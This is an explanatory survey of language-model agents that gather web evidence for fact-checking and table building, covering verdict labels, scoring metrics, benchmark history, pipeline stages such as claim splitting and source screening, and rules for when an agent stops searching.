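# Language-Model Agents That Gather Web Evidence for Fact-Checking and Dataset Building

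## What are these systems, and what problem are they built for?

A large language model is a program that writes text using language patterns learned from a very large body of documents. When connected to a search engine, it can search the web, read the results and answer with sources. Developers now use these systems for automated fact-checking, which takes a claim that can be checked against evidence and gives a verdict on whether it is true. They also use them to build datasets, turning a request, often a single sentence, into a table of facts with a source for each.

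*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States. No single page has enough evidence to support it. A system has to find the Wikipedia article on the riots, read that they happened in Los Angeles County, then find the article on the county and read that it has more people than any other. A careful system also keeps a record of both pages and passages, called the verdict's provenance, so that a reader can check the work.

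*How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a request to identify all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The system has to find the list of companies, find a page that names each company's directors, and record each name and the page it came from. The results form a table with a row for each director and columns for company, director and source page. These columns are the table's schema, and each cell holds one value.

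Fact-checking and dataset building both require a system to find pages, read them, extract facts, and record their sources. A fact-checking system must then weigh those facts against the claim and choose a label. When the system is building a table, the bigger worry is often missing entries, since a list with half the directors may be accurate but still useless to someone who studies boards.

### Why people want to automate the work

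Fact-checkers cannot read, let alone check, everything that people publish. Full Fact (2025), a British charity, says its team can go through only a "tiny fraction" of published material. It is the largest independent fact-checker in the UK and writes at most ten full fact-checks a day, according to *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, an article on how fact-checkers choose their claims.

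Fact-checking is a small profession worldwide, and it has started to shrink. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab as of June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. In the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time staff, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year.

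Demand for fact-checking is easier to measure now that people put their questions to chatbots in public. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests on the social network X between February and September 2025, all to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity. That is roughly 6,400 a day. If each of Ryan's 437 projects matched Full Fact's ceiling of ten full checks a day, which most could not come close to doing, the world's output would be 4,370 a day.

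The comparison is crude because several users may ask about the same post, some requests are jokes, and a full fact-check is far more thorough than a chatbot's reply. Not every false claim deserves a professional's time, either. In *Fact-checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) writes that hundreds of thousands of false claims circulate each day and argues for choosing among them by the harm each could cause. But triage still leaves more claims than fact-checkers can handle. Full Fact's software discards more than 99% of the claims it picks up because they are opinions, predictions, repeats or too abstract to have much impact, and several dozen candidates still remain for those ten slots.

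In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 77.4% of fact-checking organisations used AI for research or information gathering. Over the next three years, 73% expected it to play a supporting role and 5.8% expected it to take the lead.

Building tables involves a different kind of volume problem. A table of seventy companies with ten directors each has 700 rows, and somebody has to open a page for every company and copy each name correctly. This work is easy for a person but takes a long time.

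### Agents, tools and places to look

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result before choosing the next one. Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A tool is any outside program the model can run, such as a search engine, and a tool call is the text the model writes to run it.

The search mechanism can be simple. In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) told a model in its instructions that it could use a search engine by writing "SEARCH:" followed by a query. An ordinary program scanned the model's output for that word, sent the query to a search service, and added a summary of the results to the conversation. For a claim about oil prices, the model searched for the price in June 2008 and got back, among other figures,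 $132.32 a barrel for Brent crude. It could search any number of times before answering.

A multi-agent system has two or more agents that pass messages or share a record of the work. Each agent has its own context, which is the text a model can see as it works. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and decides when the work is done. For the board-member request, an orchestrator might give each agent a few companies and merge the lists they return. In a fact-checking system, the judge is the model call that reads the claim and the collected evidence and gives the verdict.

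The evidence can come from the open web or from an evidence store. Searching the open web means using whatever a live search engine returns at that moment. An evidence store is a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can repeat a test and get the same pages. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes the store for AVeriTeC, a widely used set of test claims, as holding about 1,000 web articles per claim. The open web covers far more, but it changes from week to week and may contain a published fact-check of the claim under test. Evidence that gives away the answer in this way is called leakage.

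### The four verdicts

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, use four labels:

- *Supported*: the evidence bears the claim out.
- *Refuted*: the evidence contradicts the claim.
- *Not enough evidence*: suitable evidence cannot be found, or what there is leaves some part of the claim open.
- *Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*: the sources contradict each other, or the claim is literally true but misleads by what it leaves out. Their example is the claim that Alice has never lost an election, when Alice has only ever run unopposed.

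"Refuted" means the evidence shows that a claim is false, so a claim that merely lacks support should be labeled "not enough evidence". For example, one claim in AVeriTeC is that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. A search turns up no earlier one, but an earlier curfew might have left no trace online, so the right label is "not enough evidence". Professional fact-checkers often mark such claims false when nobody can produce support for them, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues told their annotators to depart from the professionals' label in those cases.

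A missing record can still count as evidence where one would expect a record to exist. If a government body posts all its announcements in one place and a supposed announcement isn't there, "refuted" is a fair label. The annotators' rule of thumb was to choose "not enough evidence" whenever they would still have doubts.

The line between "refuted" and "not enough info" is partly a convention. The guidelines for both datasets discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Thorne and colleagues wanted it labeled "not enough info", because a Colombian singer could hold a second citizenship and annotators were not to use their own knowledge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allowed "refuted", because so much is public about Shakira that a Canadian connection would have surfaced. A system that followed one rule would therefore score lower under the other.

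A system that answers "not enough evidence" is abstaining. This label is harder for software to use well than for a person, because a bad query and a real absence of evidence can produce the same empty result.

### Precision, recall, F1 and macro-F1

Suppose a company has ten directors, and a system returns eight names, six of them right. Precision is the share of the returned answers that are right, here 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system returned, here 6/10 = 0.60. F1 combines them:

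F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.67. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system that returned one correct name and stopped would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 would be 0.18, while a plain average would be 0.55.

Verdicts are scored the same way, separately for each label. For "refuted", precision is the share of the system's "refuted" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly refuted claims that the system labeled "refuted". Accuracy is the share of all claims that received the correct verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

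The difference matters because the labels are so uneven. In AVeriTeC's test claims, 62.0% are refuted, 25.5% supported, 6.3% conflicting and 6.2% short of evidence. Imagine 100 claims in about those proportions, and a system that never uses the two rare labels:

| Label | Claims with this label | Times the system gave it | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 62 | 70 | 58 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
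| Supported | 26 | 30 | 22 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Conflicting | 6 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Not enough evidence | 6 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

It gets 80 of 100 claims right, so its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only (0.88 + 0.79 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.42. Real models have shown the same pattern. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, without search, it scored an F1 of 0.71 on refuted claims but 0.02 on conflicting ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.39.

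The unevenness arises because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check. Ordinary users ask about a different mix. Wack and Warren examined 19,042 posts that X users questioned in early 2026 and that Grok judged true or false, and found that Grok judged 51.4% of them true. Grok can be wrong, but a system that leans towards "refuted" would probably score better on a benchmark drawn from fact-checkers than on the posts that users ask about.

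Unlike accuracy and macro-F1, the AVeriTeC score takes evidence into account. It credits a verdict only if the system's evidence is close enough to the reference evidence, which human annotators marked as sufficient.

### A short history

Organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org developed the standard methods of fact-checking by hand, mostly on political speech (*Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, 2025). In 2014, Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel framed fact-checking as a classification task for computers and collected 106 claims to test this approach. A 2017 dataset contained 12,800 claims from PolitiFact, but programs at the time judged them from their wording and facts about the speaker, without using any evidence.

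FEVER, in 2018, made finding evidence part of the task. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one person for another. They then labelled all 185,445 claims and marked the sentences that justified each label. Thorne and colleagues' program selected articles and sentences by the words they shared with the claim, then used them to classify it. It gave the right label 50.91% of the time, on a test where guessing gets about 33%. When it also had to produce the right evidence, its accuracy fell to 31.87%.

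These claims were made up and always checked against Wikipedia. AVeriTeC (2023) collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from anywhere on the web. Earlier collections of real claims had often included evidence published after the claim, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited their annotators to pages that, as far as Google could date them, were older. Search was a weak point. When they examined 20 claims closely, they found that their program's Google queries had returned useful evidence for nine, while the human annotators' questions would have returned it for 16.

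By 2024 researchers were giving language models a search tool and letting them write their own queries. Tian and colleagues tested this on PolitiFact statements, using only the labels true and false. Search raised the macro-F1 of one GPT-4 model from 58.9% to 71.7% but did not help Vicuna, a weaker open model. An agent built on GPT-3.5 reached about 60% with the open web and about 50% with a store of Wikipedia pages. On a harder successor to FEVER, search did not help the models. Tian and colleagues suspect that the models had already absorbed Wikipedia in training. If so, such tests no longer show much about how well a system searches.

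Teams of agents followed in 2025, in general research products such as Anthropic's and in fact-checking systems. More recent work focuses on the search itself. In *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, and chooses at each step whether to search it further, turn to the web or give a verdict. After each attempt, the agent reviews its run for mistakes such as a premature verdict or a redundant search, and an optimisation procedure uses that review to rewrite the agent's instructions without changing the underlying model.

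## How does a team of agents get from a claim to a verdict?

Most systems go through the same stages in roughly the same order. They split the claim into parts, write and run search queries, open pages, screen the sources, extract passages, judge the claim and write an explanation with citations. Some systems assign each stage to a different agent, while others have one agent do nearly everything. Either way, each stage works mainly from the previous stage's output, so a detail lost early is seldom recovered.

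An invented claim about an invented region can illustrate the process: "The city of Alder has doubled its bus spending since 2020, more than any other city in its region."

### Splitting the claim

This stage splits a sentence into smaller statements that a system can check one at a time. The first agent in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* writes each statement as a short logical formula with a goal in plain words, and drops any that are opinions or too vague to check. One example concerns the sumo wrestler Toyozakura Toshiaki, who "committed match-fixing, ending his career in 2011 that started in 1989". The agent turns this into four parts: he was a sumo wrestler, he committed match-fixing, his career ended in 2011, and it started in 1989. These parts leave out the claim that match-fixing ended his career, so all four could be true even if he had retired because of an injury.

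Splitting often loses relationships like this one. A good split of the Alder claim has two parts:

1. Alder's latest yearly bus spending is at least twice its 2020 spending.
2. Alder's bus spending has grown more since 2020 than that of any other city in the region.

A careless split might give "Alder has doubled its bus spending" and "Alder spends more on buses than any other city in its region". The first claim loses the start year, and the second compares the amount spent instead of its growth. To prevent this, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the model to rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense alone, identify the relationships in it, and then split it. The paper also gives a second set of instructions for checking that each part makes sense alone and keeps the relationship it should.

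Splitting a claim well helps only if each part comes with the right evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) started with 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators marked each part true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences that supported the label. The researchers then gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, the evidence in different arrangements and asked whether the whole rumour was true.

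Without splitting claims into parts, the model's macro-F1 was 0.564. It rose to 0.627 when the model had the parts, their correct labels and the sentences that matched each part. When every part came with the same set of articles instead of its own matched sentences, the score was 0.587, a gain small enough to be due to chance. With matched sentences but no labels, it was 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting. On another collection of fact-checked claims, where nobody had matched sentences to parts, splitting cut the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

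The gain of 0.06 is therefore a best case, since a working system has to match the sentences and label the parts itself. When Qwen supplied the labels, the score was 0.596 with matched sentences and 0.434 with the repeated articles. Wrong labels on the parts had led to wrong verdicts on the whole claim.

The kind of error a system makes on the parts also matters. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen's labels with those of a smaller network they had trained for the job. The small network was clearly worse at labelling parts (macro-F1 of 45.8%, against 56.9%), yet verdicts built on its labels and the matched sentences were nearly as good, at 0.584. It had labelled 35% of the parts "unverified", against Qwen's 15.8%, and Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining on a part does less damage than mislabelling it. The comparison is loose, because the small network's result varied a lot between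 runs. Abstaining so often also meant that it caught only 4% of the false parts, while Qwen caught 31%. If an agent cannot find the budgets of Alder's neighbours, it should mark the second part "not enough evidence", so that the judge is told something is missing.

### Writing queries and searching

The next stage turns each part into search strings. Several differently worded queries tend to work better than one, up to a point. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, going from one query per part to three raised macro-F1 from 0.472 to 0.600 on claims that require two Wikipedia articles. Going to five lowered it to 0.538, probably because the extra queries returned repetitive and noisy results.

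A search query can be worded as if the claim were true. Searching for "Alder doubles bus spending" will find the city's press release and the articles that copied it, while "Alder transport accounts 2020 bus expenditure" will find the spending figures, whether or not they support the claim.

An agent that starts its search with a belief about the answer can reach the wrong verdict. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in artificial worlds with a balanced set of documents for the right answer and a wrong one. Planting the wrong answer before the search cut accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the loss varied widely between agents. When the planted answer came from the user, the agent may simply have been deferring to that person. Telling agents to search for evidence against the leading answer and to open at least one source for each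 candidate did not reliably fix the problem, and opening more counter-evidence did not always make the answers more accurate. This is a reason not to expect too much from prompts like the one in *OpenFC* (2026), which tells an agent to look for evidence that could support or contradict the claim, use nothing newer than a cutoff date and invent no sources.

Some systems have a model draft an imaginary fact-check of the claim, then search with that passage instead of a query, retrieving documents that resemble it. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) hypothesizes that a draft slanted towards "true" will retrieve evidence for "true" and so bias the verdict.

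A search takes a query and usually returns about ten links with titles and snippets, so the agent misses anything ranked lower. When Tian and colleagues cut the number of results from ten to five and then to two, the macro-F1 of their GPT-4 agent fell from 66.9% to 64.7% and then 63.7%. Searching also made some of their models much worse on statements that didn't name a location, and the researchers suspect that the models had found facts about somewhere else. If there is a second town called Alder, its bus budget could easily end up in the evidence.

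Most agents can repeat this loop several times. How they choose the next query and decide when to stop is a large subject of its own.

### Opening pages, screening sources and extracting passages

To open a page, an agent supplies a link and gets back the full text. Earlier systems often skipped this step and judged claims from the search snippets. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* uses an automated browser, which can also load pages that rely on scripts, but it reads only the top-ranked credible page for each query. For Alder, that page could be the press release, and an agent that doesn't follow the link from there to the yearly accounts never sees them.

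Screening either removes some sources or labels them. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* removes them before opening any page. It looks up each site's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades publishers, and keeps sites rated at least "mostly factual" and between centre-left and centre-right. Unrated sites get a rough score based on factors such as their domain ending and how long they have been publishing. On two-article claims, only 9.6% of links passed. The paper attributes this to unreliable sources on the web, but the ratings also have limited coverage of specialist and non-American sites, so the screening could remove good pages too.

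*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each source reliable, unreliable, satire or unsure, and keeps the label attached for later stages. This loses less than a hard filter. A filter might drop the small local newspaper that reported on Alder's buses in 2020 because it has no rating, but would pass the city's own website because of its government address, even though the city benefits from the claim. Whether ratings of whole sites are very useful is a separate question.

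Extraction reduces a long page to a few sentences, stored with the page's address and sometimes a rating and a date. Gong and colleagues go further and turn sentences into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Alder, bus spending in 2020, $20 million). A triplet can't include the table's footnote explaining that most of Alder's buses didn't run that year. Their system can attach an explanatory note to an entry, but only if the model identifies the footnote as important.

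### Judging the claim and explaining the verdict

The judge turns all this into a label, sometimes with a confidence score. Suppose that the agents working on Alder have found everything:

| City | Bus spending, 2019 | 2020 | 2025 | Growth since 2020 | Growth since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $38m | $20m | $41m | 105% | 8% |
| Birchport | $30m | $28m | $39m | 39% | 30% |
| Corley | $52m | $50m | $75m | 50% | 44% |

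The first part of the claim is supported, since $41 million is more than twice $20 million. The second part is supported if "more" means percentage growth. In dollars it is false, because Corley added $25 million and Alder added $21 million. A judge that reads "more" as percentage growth and combines the two verdicts will label the whole claim "supported".

The claim as a whole is cherry-picked, though. Alder stopped most of its buses during the pandemic while its neighbours kept theirs running, so 2020 is the one starting year that makes Alder look generous. Since 2019, its spending has grown the least of the three. *Beware of deception* (2023) calls such claims half-truths and gives the example of a statement that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which left out that the government would provide them. Neither part of the Alder claim mentions 2019, so the judge will see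 that year only if an agent looked into why the 2020 figure was so low, or if whoever split the claim added a question about context.

Judges can also fail at simpler things, such as checking whether one number is double another. Language models sometimes get arithmetic wrong, so Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection*, gave an agent a code interpreter. Removing it lowered F1 by only 0.4 points on each of two test sets, while removing web search lowered F1 by 3.4 points on a set of news articles. The interpreter is still worth including for the minority of claims that depend on a calculation. Verdicts can also depend on how the evidence is presented, as *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found by varying the length of the text given to models and the position of the relevant passage in it. A decisive footnote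 in the middle of forty pages of accounts may therefore have little effect on the verdict, even after an agent has found it.

The last stage turns the verdict and the evidence into an explanation for the reader. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, every piece of evidence keeps an identifier and a web address, and the explanation has to cite them. The cited evidence often doesn't fit the reason given for the verdict. One post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. The system correctly labelled it false, but it cited a stock-photo page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos" and a general background article on China's anti-corruption campaign, which a reader couldn't use to check the verdict. The human fact-checkers had found the photograph's original caption, which placed it at a 2004 sentencing rally for convicted criminals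 in Wenzhou.

For Alder, a useful explanation would be that spending did double, from $20 million to $41 million, but most buses weren't running in the first of those years. It would also include the 8% rise since 2019, the smallest in the region, and cite the accounts of all three cities.

### Four ways to divide the work

Tian and colleagues' 2024 design has two agents because its search tool is itself a model. The main model has no web access, and the search model receives only the main model's questions, not the claim. The main model can send up to ten questions per claim but sent between one and two on average.

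In tests on 588 PolitiFact statements, pairing the models with a search model improved macro-F1 for five of the six. The largest gain, 20.5 points, came from an early GPT-4 tested on only 100 claims. Its margin of error was 9 points before search and nearly 15 after, so the exact size of the gain is very uncertain. The pairing still looks useful, because the search model scored 63.9% when given the claims directly, about eight points below what a later GPT-4 reached with its help.

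The agents retrieved PolitiFact about as often as the next nine sites combined. Since the test claims came from PolitiFact, this is leakage. Blocking the site lowered the later GPT-4's score from 70.3% to 66.9% and left GPT-3.5's unchanged, so the system wasn't just copying answers from there. Other fact-checking sites stayed available, however, including two of the ten most used sources. On a political scale from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right), the sources averaged −0.54, and their average quality rating was 0.76 to 0.80, against 0.87 for the *New York Times*. Neither political leaning nor quality predicted when searching would help. Changing the model that summarised the search results shifted the score by about two points, well within the margin of error.

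*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* uses four specialised agents to split the claim, write search queries, retrieve evidence and give a verdict, with an orchestrator that passes work between them in a fixed order. It was tested on 100 claims from each of three datasets, two based on Wikipedia and one on scientific papers. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, except that Gemini 1.5 Flash read the full pages and picked out the passages. The paper reports a 12.3% relative gain in macro-F1 over earlier methods. It also reports wins on six of seven tasks, but the scores in its table show five. The largest win was on claims that require three Wikipedia articles, where it scored 0.617 against 0.501 for the best rival. On two-article claims the gap was 0.005, which is negligible for samples this small. With Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, the four agents did worse than asking the model to reason step by step.

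Gong and colleagues' system is essentially one agent that searches the web when its knowledge graph, the public Wikidata, lacks the information it needs, though they call the design multi-agent. The system finds the names in the claim, looks up their entries and follows links outward, keeping the four most relevant at each step. It treats facts from Wikidata as more reliable than facts from web pages. For the Alder claim, Wikidata might well list the cities in the region, which the second part of the claim needs, but it probably wouldn't have their yearly bus budgets.

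Across seven datasets, the system's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of claims it got right under each label, was 74.3%, compared with 68.9% for the best earlier system. The paper's two results tables are inconsistent, though. One gives 81.3% on PolitiFact statements and the other 70.8%, and they differ by less on multi-article Wikipedia claims. With the lower figures, the average would be 72.4%, and the earlier system would do better on the PolitiFact statements. The benefit of the graph depends on the type of claim. On FEVER's Wikipedia claims, web search alone got 79.6% and the full system 91.9%. On AVeriTeC's real-world claims, web search alone got 72.4% and the full system 73.2%.

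Xu and colleagues' system, AgentFact, has five agents and handles posts with pictures. A planning agent lists what to check, and a text agent searches the web. An image agent runs a reverse image search to find other copies of the picture online, compares the copies for signs of editing, checks the post's wording against the pages where they appear, and runs a deepfake detector. A reasoning agent then gives a label and a confidence score from 1 to 5. If confidence is low, the planning agent draws up a new plan and the search starts again. An explanation agent writes up the result. If the Alder claim had come with a photograph of a packed depot, the image agent might find the same photograph on a bus manufacturer's website, where it shows a depot in another country.

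AgentFact was tested on 1,268 social-media posts that Snopes had checked, with major fact-checking sites and later pages blocked. Its macro-F1 was 48.7%, compared with 43.4% for DEFAME, an earlier agent system running on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Removing the text-search agent from an earlier version of AgentFact hurt performance far more than removing the image agent, even though pictures were central to most of the posts. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the evidence cited in Snopes's own articles, its accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 57.8% for AgentFact doing its own searches. Evidence chosen by someone who already knows the answer is easier to judge than search results, but the gap still suggests that finding evidence is harder for these systems than reading it.

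None of the four tests rewards a system for spotting a cherry-picked claim:

| System | Verdicts in the test | Treatment of partly true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | true, false | "half-true" counts as true |
| *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* | supported, not supported | no separate label |
| Gong and colleagues | supported, refuted | partly correct claims count as refuted |
| Xu and colleagues | true, false, unproven | 218 mixed or outdated claims set aside |

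The same verdict on Alder could therefore count as correct in Tian and colleagues' test and as an error in Gong and colleagues'.

### Giving agents a fact-checker's handbook

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, October 2026) used AVeriTeC, which has a label for cherry-picking, to test whether agents improve when they can consult professional guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 turned two public documents from the news agency Agence France-Presse, its fact-checking stylebook and an account of how its fact-checkers work, into instructions for agents. The instructions consist of a short main file and ten reference files on subjects such as splitting claims, wording queries, tracing statistics to their origin, and spotting cherry-picking. At each step, the agent reads the main file and opens the reference files it selects as relevant, so no model needs retraining.

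Adding the guidance to DEFAME raised accuracy on 491 AVeriTeC claims from 70.8% to 74.8% with GPT-4o and from 69.4% to 74.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Two newer open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5, gained 3.0 and 2.2 points, though the gain for Qwen3.5 could be due to chance. On 199 claims checked against the open web, the three models tested gained between 5.6 and 7.0 points. Macro-F1 on AVeriTeC also rose, but it was still only 50.2% with GPT-4o, so the system probably still does poorly on rarer labels such as cherry-picking.

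Giving the agents the original documents hardly helped, adding 0.4 points with GPT-4o and 1.2 with GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues think this is because the originals mix broad principles with procedures meant for people. Most of the gain came from using the guidance while searching, which alone added 3.0 points with either model. Using it for the verdict as well added another 1.0 points with GPT-4o and 1.8 with GPT-4o-mini.

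One claim was that Donald Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. Without guidance, the agent found an order encouraging vaccination and a mandate for soldiers, and labeled the evidence conflicting. With guidance, it searched for Trump's statements and for executive orders, found that public health is mainly the responsibility of state and local governments, and correctly answered "refuted".

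The guidance makes each check more expensive because the model has to process far more text. With GPT-4o, the cost per claim rose from 1.1 cents to 7.0 cents. GPT-4o-mini with the guidance cost only 0.4 cents per claim but was more accurate than GPT-4o without it.

Guidance can also make an agent too strict. For the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas, the agent without guidance found estimates of 53 to 54%, accepted them as close enough, and answered "supported", which matched the reference label. The agent with guidance looked for a direct statistic for 2020, found only a speech by the president and a figure for 2022, and answered "not enough evidence".

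## How does an agent decide what to search for next, and when to stop?

After reading a few pages, an agent has to choose between giving a verdict and searching again. If it stops too early, it may miss the page that settles the claim. If it searches for too long, it costs more and may collect passages that are on topic but don't bear on the claim. The search controller is the part of the system that makes this choice and decides what to search for next. It can be a fixed rule, the language model itself, or a mixture of the two.

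### Five kinds of search controller

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, explain five controllers with an invented claim: "The founder of Acme was born in France." Checking it takes three passages:

1. Mira founded Acme.
2. Mira was born in Alder.
3. Alder is a city in France.

(This Alder is unrelated to the one in the bus example.) No single passage is enough, and the third shares no important word with the claim except "France". Whatever the controller does, the judge reads the claim and at most eight passages.

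A single pass uses the claim as its only query. In a small evidence store, this might return all three passages. On the open web, it would probably return pages about Acme and about French founders, but nothing about Alder, which the claim doesn't mention.

A gate adds a check after each search. The program gives the model the passages found so far and prompts it to judge whether they are enough and, if not, to name the missing fact. With the first two passages, the model can reply that Alder's country is missing, and the program searches for it. The gate fails if the model assumes that Alder is in France or overlooks that the passages don't include its country.

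With a ledger of questions, the model writes up to three questions before any search, such as "Who founded Acme?", "Where was Acme's founder born?" and "Is that place in France?" The program searches for each one, then the model marks the questions it can answer and writes one follow-up query for each of the others. The list makes it harder to overlook part of the claim, but the model writes it before it has found the names Mira and Alder, so the last two questions make poor queries. If the first round finds only Mira's name, the follow-up round can search for Mira's birthplace but not yet for Alder.

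A dependency controller puts each answer into the next query. If "Who founded Acme?" returns "Mira", the next query is "Where was Mira born?", and if that returns "Alder", the next is "Which country is Alder in?" After each search, the model has to quote the text that supports its answer, and a program checks the quotation against the source. If the check fails, the controller can reword the query but can't continue with a guess. This design fits the Acme claim best, but it also has the most steps that can fail, and an error in identifying the founder would carry through every later query.

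At each step, a free agent chooses whether to search by keywords, by meaning or both, read a passage with the text around it, re-rank what it has found, or finish. Pavlíček and colleagues allow it six searches. It might take the same route as the dependency controller, or it might read on from the sentence about Mira and find the birthplace without another search. It might also finish with one of the three passages missing.

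In Pavlíček and colleagues' own tests, none of the other four reliably gave better verdicts than the single pass.

### FIRE: a verdict or another search

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) combines the decision to keep searching with the judgment of the claim. At each step, a single model call returns a verdict if the model is confident and a new search query if it isn't. The model starts with no evidence, so it can settle a claim from what it learned in training without searching. After a set number of searches, it must give a verdict with the information it has.

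The system was tuned on 631 claims, using GPT-4o-mini. The model often sent nearly the same query again, even when told to look for something new, and a prompt asking for more varied queries didn't help. Ending the search after two almost identical queries or results in a row cut the search cost from $0.44 to $0.29 with no loss in F1.

Xie and colleagues also suspected that the model was overconfident, so they tried forcing it to search before giving any verdict:

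| Rule | Search cost | F1 on true claims | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| At least one search | $0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| At least two searches | $0.87 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The forced searches roughly doubled the search cost and didn't improve the verdicts. Xie and colleagues think most of the claims were simple enough to need little searching, and that the extra results may have added noise.

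On 559 claims from three other collections, FIRE cost $0.34 in total, compared with $3.36 for SAFE, an earlier system that makes a fixed number of searches. Accuracy was similar. These collections are a weak test of searching, because GPT-4o did about as well on two of the three with search switched off. The only labels were also true and false, so the system never had to recognise that evidence was missing. Of 135 mistakes examined, 16 came from relying on false facts the model had learned in training, and 30 from missing or inaccurate evidence.

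*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested an agent of this type on harder claims. The agent got 47.6% of 63 AVeriTeC claims right, compared with 38.1% for a single search, and 56.4% of 55 climate claims, compared with 60.0%. Those gaps amount to six claims and two claims, so neither means much. The agent was wrong on over half of the AVeriTeC claims but asked for a second search on only a quarter of them. The same model got 87.3% right with evidence chosen by human annotators, so the agent often lacked the evidence it needed and failed to detect this.

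### Other ways to decide when to stop

Search agents often seem to stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that, in 76.5% of runs, search agents trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good attempts at a task) answered before they had enough evidence.

One remedy is to take the decision to stop away from the agent. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses a small, separately trained network to score the evidence from 0 to 1, and the agent stops once the score passes a threshold. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) instead lists the facts that an answer requires and checks whether the evidence states each of them. For the Acme claim, the list would contain the three facts above. If a search had found only two, the check would fail and show which one was missing. The check doesn't test whether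 the passages are true, and it depends on having the right list.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop or Clarify?*, point out that being unsure is not a sufficient reason to search, because another search may not help. Their rule adds the estimated risk of stopping now to the estimated benefit of another search and subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.10. The system searches again if the total is above 0.56. It estimates the benefit from the 20 most similar earlier cases in which it searched again. Suppose the risk of stopping is 0.60. The system searches again if the estimated benefit is 0.15, which gives a total of 0.65, but stops if the benefit is −0.05, which gives 0.45, even though it is just as unsure.

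On scientific claims, this rule reached 71.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for a version that used only the risk. But the system made exactly one extra search for every scientific claim and every claim in a political dataset. The number of extra searches varied only on FEVER's Wikipedia claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the rule can tell which claims need another search.

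Searching for too long costs money and can also make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models a set of questions, half of which had no answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search, the models' accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let one model, o4-mini, search for up to 19 turns, its accuracy levelled off after about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining. A fact-checking agent that searches for too long may likewise find something that looks like an answer when the right label is "not enough evidence".

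There is no standard for how many searches are enough. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026) found that accuracy on factual questions rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. On long browsing tasks, where agents typically made 14 to 33 searches, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) estimates that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy.

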